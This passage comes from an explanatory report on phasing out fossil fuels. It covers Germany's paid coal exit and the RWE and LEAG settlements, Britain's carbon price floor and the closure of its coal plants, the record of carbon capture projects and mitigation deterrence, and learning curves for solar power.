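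As defenders of the treaties point out, states have won more often than investors across all treaty cases, and many other cases were settled. Fossil-fuel investors have done better than average. In a 2021 study for IISD, Lea Di Salvatore found that they had won 72% of the cases in which a tribunal ruled on the merits. That figure excludes cases that failed on jurisdiction, as TC Energy's did. Many of the older cases were also about seized oilfields, where the investor had a stronger claim than a company facing a climate law.

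### The World Court's climate opinion

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that states have a legal duty to protect the climate from greenhouse gas emissions. It added that a state may breach that duty by granting exploration licences or subsidising fossil fuels without taking appropriate action to limit the harm.

This should help governments defend climate measures. A tribunal will find it harder to call a drilling ban arbitrary if the government was acting on a legal duty, and a company that invests now can hardly claim it expected the rules never to tighten. In its campaign statement *ISDS is a threat to our collective future* (2026), the European Trade Justice Coalition argues that arbitrators must now interpret investment treaties consistently with climate law.

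But the opinion is not binding and does not cancel any treaty. A government can have a good legal reason to close a mine and still owe the owner compensation, just as it must pay for a house it demolishes to build a railway. The opinion also gives little guidance on how to value an oilfield when meeting the climate duty would reduce demand for oil. If tribunals took that into account, they would award less for expected profits. The $306 million field in the earlier example would be worth about $77 million if climate policy cut its productive life from 15 years to five.

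## Closing coal plants in Germany and Britain

A government that closes coal plants has to decide whether to compensate their owners. Germany agreed to pay €4.35 billion to its two main lignite companies, and some of its plants may run until 2038. Britain did not pay owners to close their plants, and its last coal plant shut in September 2024.

### Germany's coal commission and the 2020 law

In June 2018 the German government set up a coal commission with members from industry, trade unions, environmental groups and the mining regions. Coal had supplied 37% of the country's electricity in 2017. In January 2019 the commission recommended closing the last plant by 2038, and 27 of its 28 voting members agreed.

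The government also considered three options without compensation, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2418* (2024). It could have relied on the EU's carbon market, but the emissions cuts might then have happened in other countries. A national minimum carbon price was hard to set because a low one would do little and a high one might close many plants at once. Ordering plants to close without payment would have interfered more with the owners' property rights.

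Germany's law of August 2020 limited coal capacity to 30 gigawatts at the end of 2022, 17 gigawatts in April 2030 and zero at the end of 2038. Owners of plants burning hard coal, the higher-grade kind, could bid in auctions for a payment to close early. Those who waited too long risked a closure order with no payment. In the first auction, in December 2020, owners of 4.8 gigawatts won about €317 million, or roughly €66,000 per megawatt, compared with a maximum of €165,000. The owner of Moorburg, a plant in Hamburg, bid to close it even though it had opened only in 2015, so the owner evidently expected little profit from running it.

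Closures of lignite plants were harder to auction. Lignite contains too little energy to be worth moving far, so each power station depends on a nearby mine, and closing one affects the other. Two companies also owned 90% of the capacity, so there was little competition for an auction to use. The government therefore negotiated, and agreed to pay €2.6 billion to RWE, which operates in the Rhineland, and €1.75 billion to LEAG, which operates in Lusatia in the east.

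In return, the companies gave up their right to sue over the closures, including through treaty arbitration. The waiver mattered most for LEAG, whose Czech owners argued that the Energy Charter Treaty would have entitled them to compensation anyway. RWE, as a German company, would have found it harder to bring a treaty claim against Germany, although it did bring one against the Netherlands. The companies signed in early 2021, before the *Komstroy* ruling against treaty claims by investors from one EU country against another.

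The government separately promised the coal regions up to €40 billion by 2038 for projects such as railways and research institutes. It also promised nearly €5 billion for older workers who lost their jobs before they could retire. The lignite industry employed about 20,000 people, so the regional money is about €2 million per job. But most of that money is for the wider regions, and much of it pays for things Germany might have built somewhere anyway.

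### RWE's move to 2030 and the EU's approval

In October 2022, during the energy crisis, RWE agreed to close its three newest lignite units, with a combined capacity of about 3 gigawatts, in March 2030 instead of 2038. The government let two older units run for 15 months longer than planned and argued that the extra income would help make up for RWE's losses after 2030. RWE received no additional compensation. The agreement saved several villages from a mine's expansion but not Lützerath, where police removed protesters in January 2023.

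EU rules restrict state payments that might distort competition, so Germany could not pay either company until the European Commission approved the payment. The Commission opened an investigation in March 2021. It doubted that the plants, if allowed to stay open, would have run for decades more without expensive upgrades, and noted that Germany had relied on price forecasts from 2018, before carbon prices rose. It approved RWE's payment in December 2023.

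LEAG waited until November 2025 for its agreement to come into force. According to Energie-Chronik's *Agreement on ending lignite-fired power generation can finally come into force* (2025), the German parliament first had to change the contract to meet the European Commission's concerns. About €1.2 billion of LEAG's compensation is for social costs and restoring mines. The remaining €550 million or so is for lost profits, and the final amount depends on electricity and carbon prices. Clean Energy Wire reports that LEAG's plants will close in four steps, in 2028, 2029, 2035 and 2038.

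### Britain's exit without a deal

British owners closed their coal plants one by one, under several pressures that arrived within a few years. From 2008, an EU air pollution law required them either to fit equipment to remove sulphur or to close by the end of 2015 after running for at most 20,000 more hours, a little over two years of continuous operation. The owners of about 8 gigawatts of capacity chose to close, and some had used up their hours by 2013.

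In April 2013 the British government introduced the carbon price floor. Power companies already had to buy EU emission permits, but these cost only about €5 per tonne of carbon dioxide, so the government added a tax to bring the total up to a minimum. The tax began at £4.94 a tonne and reached £18.08 in April 2015. The government then froze it at £18. Because gas plants emit less than half as much as coal plants for the same amount of electricity, a tax of £18 gave gas an advantage of about £9 per megawatt-hour.

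Wholesale gas prices also roughly halved between 2013 and 2016. Wind power grew from about 5% of generation in 2012 to about 30% in 2024, while demand for electricity fell. In November 2015 the energy secretary, Amber Rudd, proposed closing all remaining coal plants by 2025, as long as new gas plants could replace them. A later government brought the deadline forward to October 2024.

| Year | Coal's share of UK generation | What happened |
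|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39% | Plants limited by the pollution law begin to close |
| 2013 | 36% | Carbon price floor begins |
| 2014 | 30% | |
| 2015 | 22% | Tax reaches £18; closure pledge |
| 2016 | 9% | |
| 2017 | 7% | |
| 2018 | 5% | |
| 2019–2022 | About 2% | Deadline moved to 2024 |
| 2023 | 1% | |
| 2024 | Under 1% | Last plant closes |

Coal lost more than half its share in a single year, nine years before the deadline Rudd had proposed, so her pledge cannot have forced those closures, though it probably discouraged owners from upgrading their plants. On 30 September 2024 the German company Uniper closed Britain's last coal plant, Ratcliffe-on-Soar in Nottinghamshire, which dated from the late 1960s.

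British coal plant owners got some public money in other ways. From the late 2010s the government paid power plants of all kinds to be available in winter. The first auction set the price at £19.40 per kilowatt a year, or about £19 million per gigawatt. Drax, the largest coal plant, converted four of its six units to burn wood pellets, with large subsidies. Several coal plants were paid to stay on standby during the winter of 2022–23.

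### How much did the carbon price contribute?

Marion Leroutier's *Carbon pricing and power sector decarbonization* (2022) compares the UK with a weighted mix of other European countries whose power-sector emissions had followed a similar path before 2013. It estimates that the UK's carbon tax cut power-sector emissions by 20–26% a year on average between 2013 and 2017. This comparison helps separate the tax's effect from the effects of cheap gas and EU pollution rules, which other countries also experienced. But the UK had more spare gas plants than many of those countries, so it might have responded more strongly to cheap gas even without the tax.

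*How effective is carbon pricing?* (Jan Abrell, Mirjam Kosch and Sebastian Rausch, 2022) gives a much lower figure, a reduction of 6.2% between 2013 and 2016. It uses machine learning to predict how much each plant would have generated without the tax. This method mostly captures owners running coal plants less and gas plants more, and is less suited to measuring closures that the tax caused. The study also ends a year earlier than Leroutier's. The tax almost certainly sped up coal's decline, but the two estimates are too far apart to show precisely how much of the decline it caused.

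Much of the early cut in emissions came from replacing coal with gas, which is also a fossil fuel. Gas rose from 28% of the UK's electricity generation in 2012 to 42% in 2016, then fell to about 30% by 2024 as wind power grew.

### The miners who had already lost their jobs

Britain had few coal miners left to oppose a tax on coal power by the time it introduced one. In early 1984 the state-owned coal industry had about 170 pits and more than 180,000 miners. When its managers planned to close 20 pits, the miners went on strike for a year and lost. Most of the remaining pits closed over the next decade. The last deep mine, Kellingley in Yorkshire, closed in December 2015, a month after Rudd's announcement. By then, power stations were burning mostly imported coal.

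Miners received redundancy pay, but for years their towns got little to replace the pits. *Job Displacement Costs of Phasing out Coal* (Juan-Pablo Rud, Michael Simmons and colleagues) found that a year after losing their jobs, British miners earned 80–90% less than similar workers who had kept theirs. Their losses were still significant after 15 years. *The State of the Coalfields* (2014), by researchers at Sheffield Hallam University, counted 50 jobs for every 100 working-age residents in the former coalfields, compared with 67 nationally.

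Britain's mine closures had nothing to do with climate policy, but they left few miners, the group with the most reason to oppose it. Britain's exit from coal power therefore looks easier than it was, because mining families had already borne much of the hardship.

Germany subsidised its hard-coal mines for decades and offered miners early retirement. The last of these mines closed in December 2018. Lignite mining continued, and RWE's power subsidiary still had about 7,500 lignite jobs when the European Commission approved its compensation.

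### Were German owners paid for plants that would have closed anyway?

The answer for RWE depends on the year used for the calculation. An old lignite plant turns about 36% of the energy in its fuel into electricity and emits about 1.1 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. On the mining costs Germany gave the European Commission, fuel comes to about €17 per megawatt-hour of electricity. At average market prices, the plant would have earned the following before its own upkeep:

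| Year | Electricity price (€/MWh) | Carbon price (€/tonne) | Left after fuel and carbon (€/MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 30.5 | 25 | −14 |
| 2021 | 96.8 | 53 | 21 |
| 2022 | 235.4 | 81 | 129 |

In 2020, when the government settled on the payment, such a plant was losing money. The loss is a little misleading, because about three quarters of the fuel cost is the fixed cost of the mine, which RWE would have paid as long as the mine stayed open, and because power companies sell much of their electricity years ahead. Even so, a plant that barely covered its costs was unlikely to run for many more years.

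Two years later the same kind of plant was extremely profitable. Germany commissioned a new calculation, which counted lost profits only up to the end of 2026. It estimated that closing eight of RWE's units early would lose the company profits with a present value of €2.2 billion. The payment, which RWE would receive in instalments until 2029, had a present value of €1.7 billion. But for the units closing last, the calculation used market prices from late October and early November 2022, when the energy crisis was still severe. Germany defended this by arguing that RWE could have sold its future electricity at those prices at the time.

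Counting only unrecovered capital gives a much lower figure. RWE would have written off the full cost of 14 of its 16 plants by the time they closed. The other two, which opened in 2012, would still have about €570 million left to write off in 2030, less than a quarter of the payment. Eight local energy companies told the European Commission that RWE had no right to be shielded from new rules until it had recovered every investment. They cited a 2018 paper by the German parliament's research service, which concluded that the state could in principle close older plants without compensation if they had paid for themselves.

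RWE's payment looks too generous given what the government knew in 2020, but the war in Ukraine then made it look like a bargain. LEAG's later agreement handles this uncertainty better, because the payment for lost profits should shrink if high carbon prices would have made its plants unprofitable anyway.

Many German plants have since closed without being ordered to. The auctions ended in 2023, and in September 2026 the grid regulator decided it did not need to order any closures that year, because capacity was already below the limit for 2029 (Collins and Wettengel (2026), in *German regulator says no new coal operation bans needed*). This suggests that market conditions and the threat of being forced to close without payment were enough to make many owners close their plants. It does not prove that the auction payments were unnecessary, because some plants had closed earlier with that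 money.

### What happened to the emission permits

Closing a coal plant in the EU may not reduce total emissions by as much as the plant emitted. The EU issues a fixed number of emission permits, and if a German plant no longer needs its permits, a Polish plant or an Italian cement works can use them. Economists call this the waterbed effect, because pushing emissions down in one place makes them rise in another.

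The 2020 law allowed for this by providing for Germany to cancel permits equal to the additional reductions from its closures. These reductions are hard to calculate because gas plants and imports replace some of the lost electricity and need permits too. In the decision of December 2023, Germany still described the cancellation as a future step, although RWE had closed six units by then. The promise should therefore not count as a saving until Germany has cancelled the permits.

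The EU also has a reserve that withdraws permits when too many go unused. In most years with a large surplus, the reserve takes in 24% of the surplus, and most of the permits it holds eventually expire. If a closure left 10 million permits unused and the reserve withdrew 24% of the remainder each year, it would withdraw about 7.5 million over five years. It would withdraw fewer if other companies used the permits sooner or the surplus ran out.

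Germany estimated that closing some of RWE's units early would save 51 million tonnes before any such effects. Dividing the €2.6 billion by this gives about €51 a tonne, but Germany warned against using such a figure. The figure leaves out RWE's other units, which would lower the cost per tonne, and the waterbed effect, which would raise it.

### The case for paying

Germany had recently found that forcing plants to close could be expensive. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, it shortened the operating lives of its nuclear plants without compensating the owners. The owners sued, and the Swedish company Vattenfall also began treaty arbitration. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion to end the disputes. RWE, which had an obvious interest in being paid, argued that a rational government would pay for the same certainty when closing coal plants.

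The contract also fixed a timetable while prices were still low. RWE closed several units in 2021 and 2022, just as they were becoming very profitable, and might well have kept them open without the contract. The benefit was only partial, because the government brought some coal units back from reserve during the gas shortage. New Energy World reports that when the European Commission approved LEAG's payment, it accepted that other policies would not have given the same certainty.

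It is less clear how much the payments increased support for the coal exit. The coal commission approved its compromise almost unanimously, but a year later eight of its former members accused the government of departing from it. In May 2020 a new hard-coal plant, Datteln 4, began operating even though the commission had advised against it. The far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD), which wants to reverse the coal exit, now leads national polls, according to The Express Tribune's *Germany may continue to run some coal plants* (2026). People vote for the AfD for many reasons, so its success does not prove that the regional spending failed, but the coal exit remains politically disputed despite the payments.

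### Why Britain is hard to copy

Britain's coal plants and RWE's were both mostly old. Thirteen of RWE's 16 installations opened in the 1960s or 1970s, around the same time as Ratcliffe. Fuel was a more important difference than age. British plants bought hard coal on the world market, while RWE dug lignite from its own nearby mines at a low and mostly fixed cost. A rising carbon price can close gas plants before lignite plants, as happened in Rhoden's model, so a tax of £18 would have been much less effective in the Rhineland.

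Britain had also built many gas plants in the 1990s and was not using them fully. When coal became more expensive, these gas plants could run more, which is why coal's share could fall so far in one year without blackouts. Germany had gas plants too, but it was closing its nuclear plants at the same time, the last of them in April 2023. Germany also has far more power lines to its neighbours, so a national carbon tax would have led it to import more electricity from coal plants abroad.

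A country with few miners, spare gas capacity and old plants that burn imported coal could probably follow Britain's example. Few countries that still burn a lot of coal fit that description. China and India have younger plants, large mining workforces and much less gas.

### How public argument kept coal in Germany

Buschmann and Oels (2019), in *The overlooked role of discourse in breaking carbon lock-in*, argue that the way people talk about energy can keep a technology in use, which they call discursive lock-in. In their account, two views competed in Germany from the 1980s. Supporters of one wanted renewable power to replace both nuclear and fossil fuels. Supporters of the other argued for a mix of sources because they considered renewables unreliable and expensive.

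In 2010 Angela Merkel's government presented nuclear power as a safe bridge to a renewable future. After Fukushima, politicians who had said Germany needed nuclear plants until renewables were ready said the same about efficient coal and gas plants. Between 2012 and 2014, critics warned of a "cost tsunami" from renewable subsidies, and the government then limited how fast subsidised renewables could grow. By 2018 nearly everyone accepted that coal would have to go eventually, so the debate turned to when and how. That October, 50,000 people protested against clearing Hambach forest for a lignite mine.

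Buschmann and Oels base their account on 21 earlier publications and acknowledge that they developed the argument after reading them, so it is a plausible interpretation that they did not test. What people said is also hard to separate from their interests, since coal companies and mining unions would have defended their plants in any case. The concern about supply was partly justified, because nuclear plants that run day and night were closing. The strongest evidence for their view is the comparison with other countries. German and Swiss media treated Fukushima as proof that nuclear power was dangerous, while British and French media treated it as a natural disaster, and the policies that followed also differed.

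### The 2030 date in late 2026

Supply and cost are again the main arguments for keeping coal. In November 2026 the premier of North Rhine-Westphalia, the state where RWE's plants are, cast doubt on the 2030 coal exit for both reasons (Amelang, 2026, *NRW state premier casts doubt on 2030 coal exit in Rhineland*). The government had repeatedly delayed auctions for new backup plants. The first auction finished only that month, and gas projects won all the contracts. The new plants have until 2031 to start running, a year after the coal units are due to close.

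RWE still wants to keep to the 2030 date. Its chief executive, Markus Krebber, said in August that the contract clearly settled the matter (trend.at's *Deutsche RWE hält an Kohleausstieg 2030 fest* (2026)). RWE also stands to make money from the replacements, because it won contracts for three gas plants with a combined capacity of 2.1 gigawatts. The federal economy minister, Katherina Reiche, said in September that the exit stood (*Reiche hält an Kohleausstieg 2030 in NRW fest* (2026)).

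The agreement allows the government to keep RWE's last three units in reserve until the end of 2033. By law it had to review the coal exit by 15 August 2026, but it postponed the review until 2027 to take the gas auctions into account. Amelang quotes Andreas Löschel, who chairs the government's expert commission on the energy transition, as warning that the state "could well run into problems" in the winters of 2031 and 2032.

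## Carbon capture and other technologies that extend the life of fossil fuels

Instead of closing a fossil-fuel plant, its owner can fit it with carbon capture and storage (CCS), which separates carbon dioxide from the exhaust gas and stores it underground. CCS could cut some emissions that are hard to avoid any other way. But the prospect of adding it later can also give governments a reason to keep a plant open or approve a new one.

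### How capture works on a power plant

Carbon dioxide makes up only about an eighth of a coal plant's exhaust, and most of the rest is nitrogen. Compressing and burying all the exhaust would cost far too much, so the plant has to separate the carbon dioxide first. It cools the exhaust, removes the sulphur dioxide and blows the gas up a tower while a solution of amines, chemicals related to ammonia, trickles down. The amines bind the carbon dioxide. In another tower, steam heats the solution to about 120°C, which releases nearly pure carbon dioxide, and the plant then reuses the solution.

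Compressors then squeeze the gas until it is almost as dense as a liquid, and a pipeline carries it to a well. The operator injects it at least 800 metres down into porous rock that holds salt water or once held oil or gas. A layer of dense rock above keeps the gas from rising.

Most of the energy goes into heating the solution, with steam that would otherwise drive the turbine. The compressors and fans also need electricity. At Boundary Dam, a coal plant in Saskatchewan, Canada, the unit with capture equipment generates about 160 megawatts and delivers about 110, though capture doesn't account for the whole difference because every coal plant uses some of its own power.

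For a worked example, take a Chinese coal plant. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Technology interactions reshape the economics of China's coal power decarbonization*, put the fleet's average emissions at 805 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. Suppose the equipment captures 90% of this and uses a quarter of the plant's output. For every kilowatt-hour the plant used to deliver, it now delivers 0.75, so the chimney emits

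805 × 0.1 / 0.75 ≈ 107 grams per kilowatt-hour

Coal mines also leak methane. If the leaks had the same warming effect as 60 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour before carbon capture, they now come to 80 grams, because the plant burns a third more coal for each kilowatt-hour it delivers. The total falls from 865 grams to 187, a cut of 78%.

Breakdowns matter more than either of these losses. If the capture equipment works only 70% of the time and the plant keeps running the rest of the time, the chimney emits an average of about 360 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour.

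### Boundary Dam, Petra Nova and Gorgon

SaskPower started capturing carbon dioxide from one unit of its Boundary Dam plant in 2014. It aimed to capture 90% of the unit's emissions, according to The Boilermaker Reporter's *SaskPower to capture 90% of Unit 3 CO2 at Boundary Dam plant*. The equipment can capture up to a million tonnes a year, according to S&P Global. SaskPower's *BD3 Status Update* (2026) reports that it had captured 7.3 million tonnes by the end of 2025. That averages about 650,000 tonnes a year, though the amount was especially low in 2021 because of a series of compressor failures.

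The unit captured the most carbon dioxide in 2024, at 848,388 tonnes. SaskPower's *BD3 Status Update* (2025) reports that it still emitted 364 grams per kilowatt-hour in the last quarter of that year. That is roughly a third of what an old lignite plant emits, but about the same as a European gas plant with no capture equipment.

Petra Nova, a carbon capture project in Texas, began operating in 2017. It was designed to capture 1.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from part of a coal plant's exhaust, but captured about 17% less than planned in its first three years. The owners sold the carbon dioxide for oil production and shut the equipment down in 2020, when oil prices collapsed. It restarted in 2023.

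The Gorgon gas project, off Western Australia, removes carbon dioxide from natural gas before export. The state required Chevron, the operator, to bury at least 80% of that carbon dioxide. Exports began in 2016, but injection did not start until 2019, and problems with water and sand in the wells have restricted it since. In 2023–24 Gorgon buried about 30% of the carbon dioxide it removed.

These projects failed in different ways, and only Petra Nova closed mainly for financial reasons. Sleipner, a Norwegian gas project, has stored carbon dioxide under the North Sea since 1996, which shows that long-term storage can work. Norway's carbon tax made it expensive to release the carbon dioxide instead.

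### Cancelled projects and feasible growth

Most planned carbon capture projects never operate. In *Feasible deployment of carbon capture and storage and the requirements of climate targets*, Kazlou, Cherp and Jewell (2024) found that 88% of the capacity that companies planned between 1972 and 2018 failed to materialise. For power plants the figure was over 90%. By comparison, 45% of the capacity in early American nuclear plans failed to materialise.

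Kazlou and colleagues used these rates to estimate how much carbon capture capacity could exist by 2030. If companies pursued only the projects they had announced by 2022, and these failed as often as earlier ones, the world would be able to capture 70 million tonnes of CO2 a year. If companies doubled their plans by 2025 and projects failed only as often as those in the American nuclear industry, capacity would reach 370 million tonnes. In the median pathway that limits warming to 1.5°C, it reaches 900 million.

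The doubling did not happen. IEA's *Policy and financing momentum sustain CCUS progress despite setbacks* (2026) puts total potential capacity at about 425 million tonnes, much of it delayed towards 2035. (CCUS is CCS plus uses for the captured gas.) IEA's *Financing CCUS at Scale* projects that operating capacity will nearly double by 2030, which would put it near the lower end of Kazlou and colleagues' range. About 90% of the projects announced for 2035 lack a final investment decision.

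The IEA gives two figures for today's carbon capture capacity, 50 million and 60 million tonnes a year. CCSA's *How many projects are there in operation around the world?*, from a British industry association, cites 64 million. All three figures are less than 0.2% of the world's fossil emissions. Around 60% of the capacity is at natural gas processing plants, which have to remove carbon dioxide anyway before selling the gas.

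For the longer term, Kazlou and colleagues compared 641 climate pathways with the past growth of wind, solar and nuclear power. CCS grew at a feasible rate in only 10% of the pathways, and nearly all of those stored less than 600 billion tonnes of CO2 by 2100. Some of the others stored more than 1,400 billion. The 10% is a share of the scenarios modellers chose to run, not the probability of meeting a climate target. Governments could also support CCS more strongly than they supported nuclear power, but CCS, unlike a nuclear plant, doesn't produce something customers want to buy.

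### Oil recovery as a source of income

Oil companies are the only natural buyers of carbon dioxide for burial, because injecting it into an ageing oilfield thins the oil and pushes more of it towards the wells. The extra oil paid for many early projects, and only 20% of today's operating storage capacity is at sites dedicated to storage, according to the IEA.

An oil company that injects captured carbon dioxide underground to extract more oil stores roughly 300 kilograms of the gas for each extra barrel. Producing and burning that barrel emits between 430 and 570 kilograms. The effect on total emissions depends on whether the barrel replaces oil from elsewhere. At 500 kilograms a barrel, the project adds to emissions if more than 60% of its oil is additional to what the world would otherwise have burned. Even then, it can emit less than producing the same oil and releasing the captured gas.

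Dedicated storage has mostly needed public money. American projects can claim a tax credit of $85 a tonne, but capture at power stations and factories typically costs more than that, and several such projects stalled or collapsed in 2025. European governments have begun to guarantee projects' revenues years ahead. This has helped projects find lenders, but 80% of industrial bidders in a recent Danish auction withdrew because they could not manage the risk that a pipeline or storage site would not be ready.

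### Better sailing ships

As Unruh noted, established firms often respond to a rival technology by improving their own. Historians call this the sailing-ship effect, after the idea that shipbuilders made faster sailing ships when steamships appeared. In a clearer example, gas companies adopted a glowing mantle after electric light arrived. It gave several times as much light from the same gas, and gas lamps stayed competitive for years.

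The original example is doubtful. Sandro Mendonça argues in *The "sailing ship effect"* (2013) that sailing ships were already improving before steam became a serious competitor. An old technology's improvement during a contest may have nothing to do with its rival.

Carbon capture fits the pattern only partly. The gas mantle gave customers better light, whereas capture equipment makes electricity more expensive and is worth installing only if someone rewards the lower emissions. More efficient coal plants are a better example, because they save their owners money and also emit less carbon.

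### How promised capture can delay cuts

Mitigation deterrence occurs when the promise or use of a technology for capturing or removing carbon delays or reduces emission cuts. Unlike the sailing-ship effect, which requires a real improvement, it can happen even if nobody builds the technology. *Mitigation deterrence effects of GGRs* (2020), a briefing on greenhouse gas removal from Lancaster University's AMDEG project, compares it to having an extra doughnut after a healthy run.

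Suppose a country emits 100 million tonnes a year and promises to reach a net 20 million. It plans to cut 50 million and remove 30 million from the air. There are three ways this could go wrong:

- **The promise fails.** The country removes only 10 million tonnes, so net emissions are 40 million.
- **Side effects add emissions.** Farmers clear forest to grow fuel for a removal project, which releases another 5 million tonnes and brings the total to 45 million.
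- **People abandon other cuts.** Airlines and cement makers each assume that the same removals will cover their emissions, and together drop 20 million tonnes of planned cuts. Net emissions are now 65 million.

Even a modest promise can do a lot of damage in the last case, because several industries can count on the same tonne.

Climate models that calculate the cheapest pathway can also encourage delay. At a 5% discount rate, removing a tonne for $200 in 50 years costs about $17 in today's money. The cheapest pathway will therefore use that later removal instead of cutting a tonne now for $50, unless the modeller limits how much removal is available.

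McLaren and Markusson, in *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets*, trace a series of such promises since the 1992 Rio summit. Nuclear power and energy efficiency came first, then CCS on fossil-fuel plants, and then burning plant matter and storing the carbon dioxide. Each began as a cheaper way to meet a target, but as other emissions cuts fell behind, the target could no longer be met in models without it. McLaren and Markusson think many scientists and modellers made these promises in good faith, and that the delay may have become visible only in hindsight.

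McLaren and Markusson's clearest example is "capture-ready" power stations. Green Alliance's *Wishful thinking about carbon removal is slowing down climate action* (2020) also describes how governments for years approved new coal plants on condition that owners could add capture equipment later. Such a plant has space for the equipment but may never get it. These approvals are good evidence that the promise of capture made new plants easier to justify, but not that governments would otherwise have refused them. McLaren and Markusson draw mainly on British examples and do not estimate what would have happened without the promises.

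### Does learning about carbon removal reduce support for cuts?

Experiments give mixed results. Victoria Campbell-Arvai and colleagues (2017), in *The influence of learning about carbon dioxide removal (CDR) on support for mitigation policies*, gave 984 American adults information about different removal methods. People who read about machines that take carbon dioxide from the air, or about burning plant matter and capturing the carbon dioxide, tended to see climate change as less of a threat, which lowered their support for emissions cuts. In some cases, reading about these methods also directly raised support, which partly offset the drop. Reading about reforestation did not make climate change seem less threatening, and it increased conservatives' support for cuts.

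An experiment with real money found no sign that learning about a technological fix for climate change makes people do less to cut emissions. In *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts* (2016), Christine Merk and colleagues told some German participants about a proposal to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Those participants bought, if anything, more carbon offsets than the rest. The result may not apply to carbon capture, though, because people may find reflecting sunlight more frightening.

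Neither experiment tests what a power company or a finance ministry would do, and their decisions probably matter more. In *Attractions of delay*, McLaren, Willis and colleagues held nine workshops to explore the political and strategic effects of removals. Such workshops can suggest how deterrence might happen but cannot measure how common it is.

### Cement and China's young coal plants

The case for CCS is strongest in industries with few alternatives. Making cement involves heating limestone, which releases carbon dioxide from the rock itself, so a kiln that runs on clean electricity still emits more than half as much as an ordinary one. A cement works at Brevik in Norway now has the industry's largest capture plant. Some chemical plants produce nearly pure carbon dioxide, which is much cheaper to capture than the carbon dioxide in a power station's exhaust.

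There is also a case for capture at young coal plants like China's, which make up about half of the world's coal capacity. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that they could emit almost 140 billion tonnes over the rest of their lives. Closing them early would eliminate jobs and waste capital, and could make the grid less stable.

Zhang and colleagues modelled three improvements at 1,885 Chinese coal plants: saving energy, burning some biomass with the coal, and capturing carbon dioxide. About 1.2 billion tonnes of annual emissions cuts would pay for themselves, mostly through energy savings. To bring the fleet's net emissions to zero, owners would have to adopt measures costing up to $56 a tonne, including substantial carbon capture. The model treats burning biomass as carbon-neutral and leaves out emissions from collecting and transporting it.

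Capture on its own would cost $58 a tonne on average, but this figure counts every tonne captured as a tonne avoided. If ordinary coal plants replaced the electricity that capture uses, the cost per tonne avoided would be about $80, assuming the same 25% energy loss as before. Running a plant for fewer hours was cheaper than capture at every plant in the study, but that comparison includes only the owner's lost profit, not the cost of replacing the electricity.

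These improvements could also keep plants open longer. The energy savings alone would cut the fleet's costs by about $20 billion a year, which makes coal cheaper to keep burning. Capture would also weaken the effect of a carbon price. In the earlier European example, an owner would replace a coal plant with wind power and storage at €42 a tonne. If capture raised the plant's running cost to €50 per megawatt-hour but cut its emissions to 0.107 tonnes, the threshold would be

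(70 − 50) / 0.107 ≈ €187 a tonne

That might be acceptable if the equipment worked as intended for the rest of the plant's life, though methane would still leak from the mines. Zhang and colleagues warn that retrofits can add to lock-in and recommend them only for plants that remain after others have closed.

Saskatchewan has chosen to keep coal as a main source of power until it can build nuclear plants, according to Energy, Oil & Gas (2025). Only one of its coal units captures carbon dioxide, so capture is unlikely to be the main reason for keeping coal. The province also has large coal reserves and wants a secure supply.

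### Separate targets and firm deadlines

In a separate article, Markusson and McLaren accept that the world will need carbon removal to balance the last emissions, even though relying on it can delay cuts. One remedy is to set separate targets for cuts and removals. If the country in the earlier example had to cut 80 million tonnes and count any removals as extra, its emissions would fall to 20 million tonnes even if every removal project failed. Sweden partly does this. Its target of net zero by 2045 requires its own emissions to fall by at least 85% from their 1990 level, so removals and other supplementary measures can cover only the remainder.

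The most useful test of a capture rule for power plants is whether a plant can keep running if capture fails. Under a "capture-ready" permit, it usually can. The 2024 US standards would have required coal plants intended to run beyond 2038 to capture 90% of their emissions from 2032, so an owner who doubted the technology would have had to plan for closure. Power companies objected that no plant had shown it could meet such a standard year after year, and Boundary Dam's record supports them. That record is also a reason not to keep a coal plant open on the promise of 90% capture. The EPA repealed the standards in September, before any owner had to choose between capture and closure.

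## Falling costs of solar, wind and batteries

*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) reports that the cost of solar power has fallen by a factor of more than 1,000 since 1958, while carbon capture has not become any cheaper in 50 years of commercial use. Solar panels and batteries are factory products, and the increasing returns that once entrenched the petrol car are now helping them compete with fossil fuels. Arthur had expected power generation to be mostly an exception to increasing returns.

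### Wright's law

In 1936 the American engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. Many other products have followed the same pattern, now called Wright's law:

*C*(*x*) = *C*₀ (*x* / *x*₀)^(−*b*)

Here *x* is cumulative production, meaning everything made so far, and *C*₀ is the unit cost when cumulative production was *x*₀. Each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−*b*), so the learning rate, the percentage by which the cost falls with each doubling, is

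1 − 2^(−*b*)

If *b* is 0.322, the learning rate is 20%. Ten doublings then leave 0.8^10, or about 11%, of the starting cost.

Ten doublings multiply cumulative production by about 1,000, which is much easier for a young technology to achieve. If an old industry has made 1,000 machines and makes 20 a year, its next doubling takes 50 years. A new industry that has made 10 and makes 5 a year needs only two years. Even with the same learning rate, the new industry's costs fall much faster.

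But someone has to buy the new machines while they are still expensive. If they cost $100 and the old ones cost $50, their cumulative production must reach about nine times its present level to match the old machines' cost at a learning rate of 20%, or about 96 times at 10%. Few customers would pay extra for years to make a product cheaper for later buyers, which is how the better technology in Arthur's model can fail to get its first user. A government can pay the extra cost instead, as several did for solar power.

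### Why coal and gas have not become much cheaper

Coal power improved greatly when the technology was new. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) traces the cost of American coal-fired electricity from 1882 to 2006. The first plants turned less than 3% of the energy in coal into electricity. By the 1960s the average was 32–34%, and it has barely changed since. Construction costs fell until 1970, then rose for two decades, partly because of pollution controls.

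The price of coal itself went up and down with no long-term trend. One reason is that people trade and store it. If mine owners expected coal to be much cheaper in five years, they would rush to sell it now, and the price would fall at once. A long, predictable decline is therefore unlikely. Another reason is that companies extract the most accessible coal, oil and gas first, and better machinery has roughly offset the difficulty of reaching the rest. Way and colleagues find that, after inflation, all three fuels cost about as much as they did 140 years ago.

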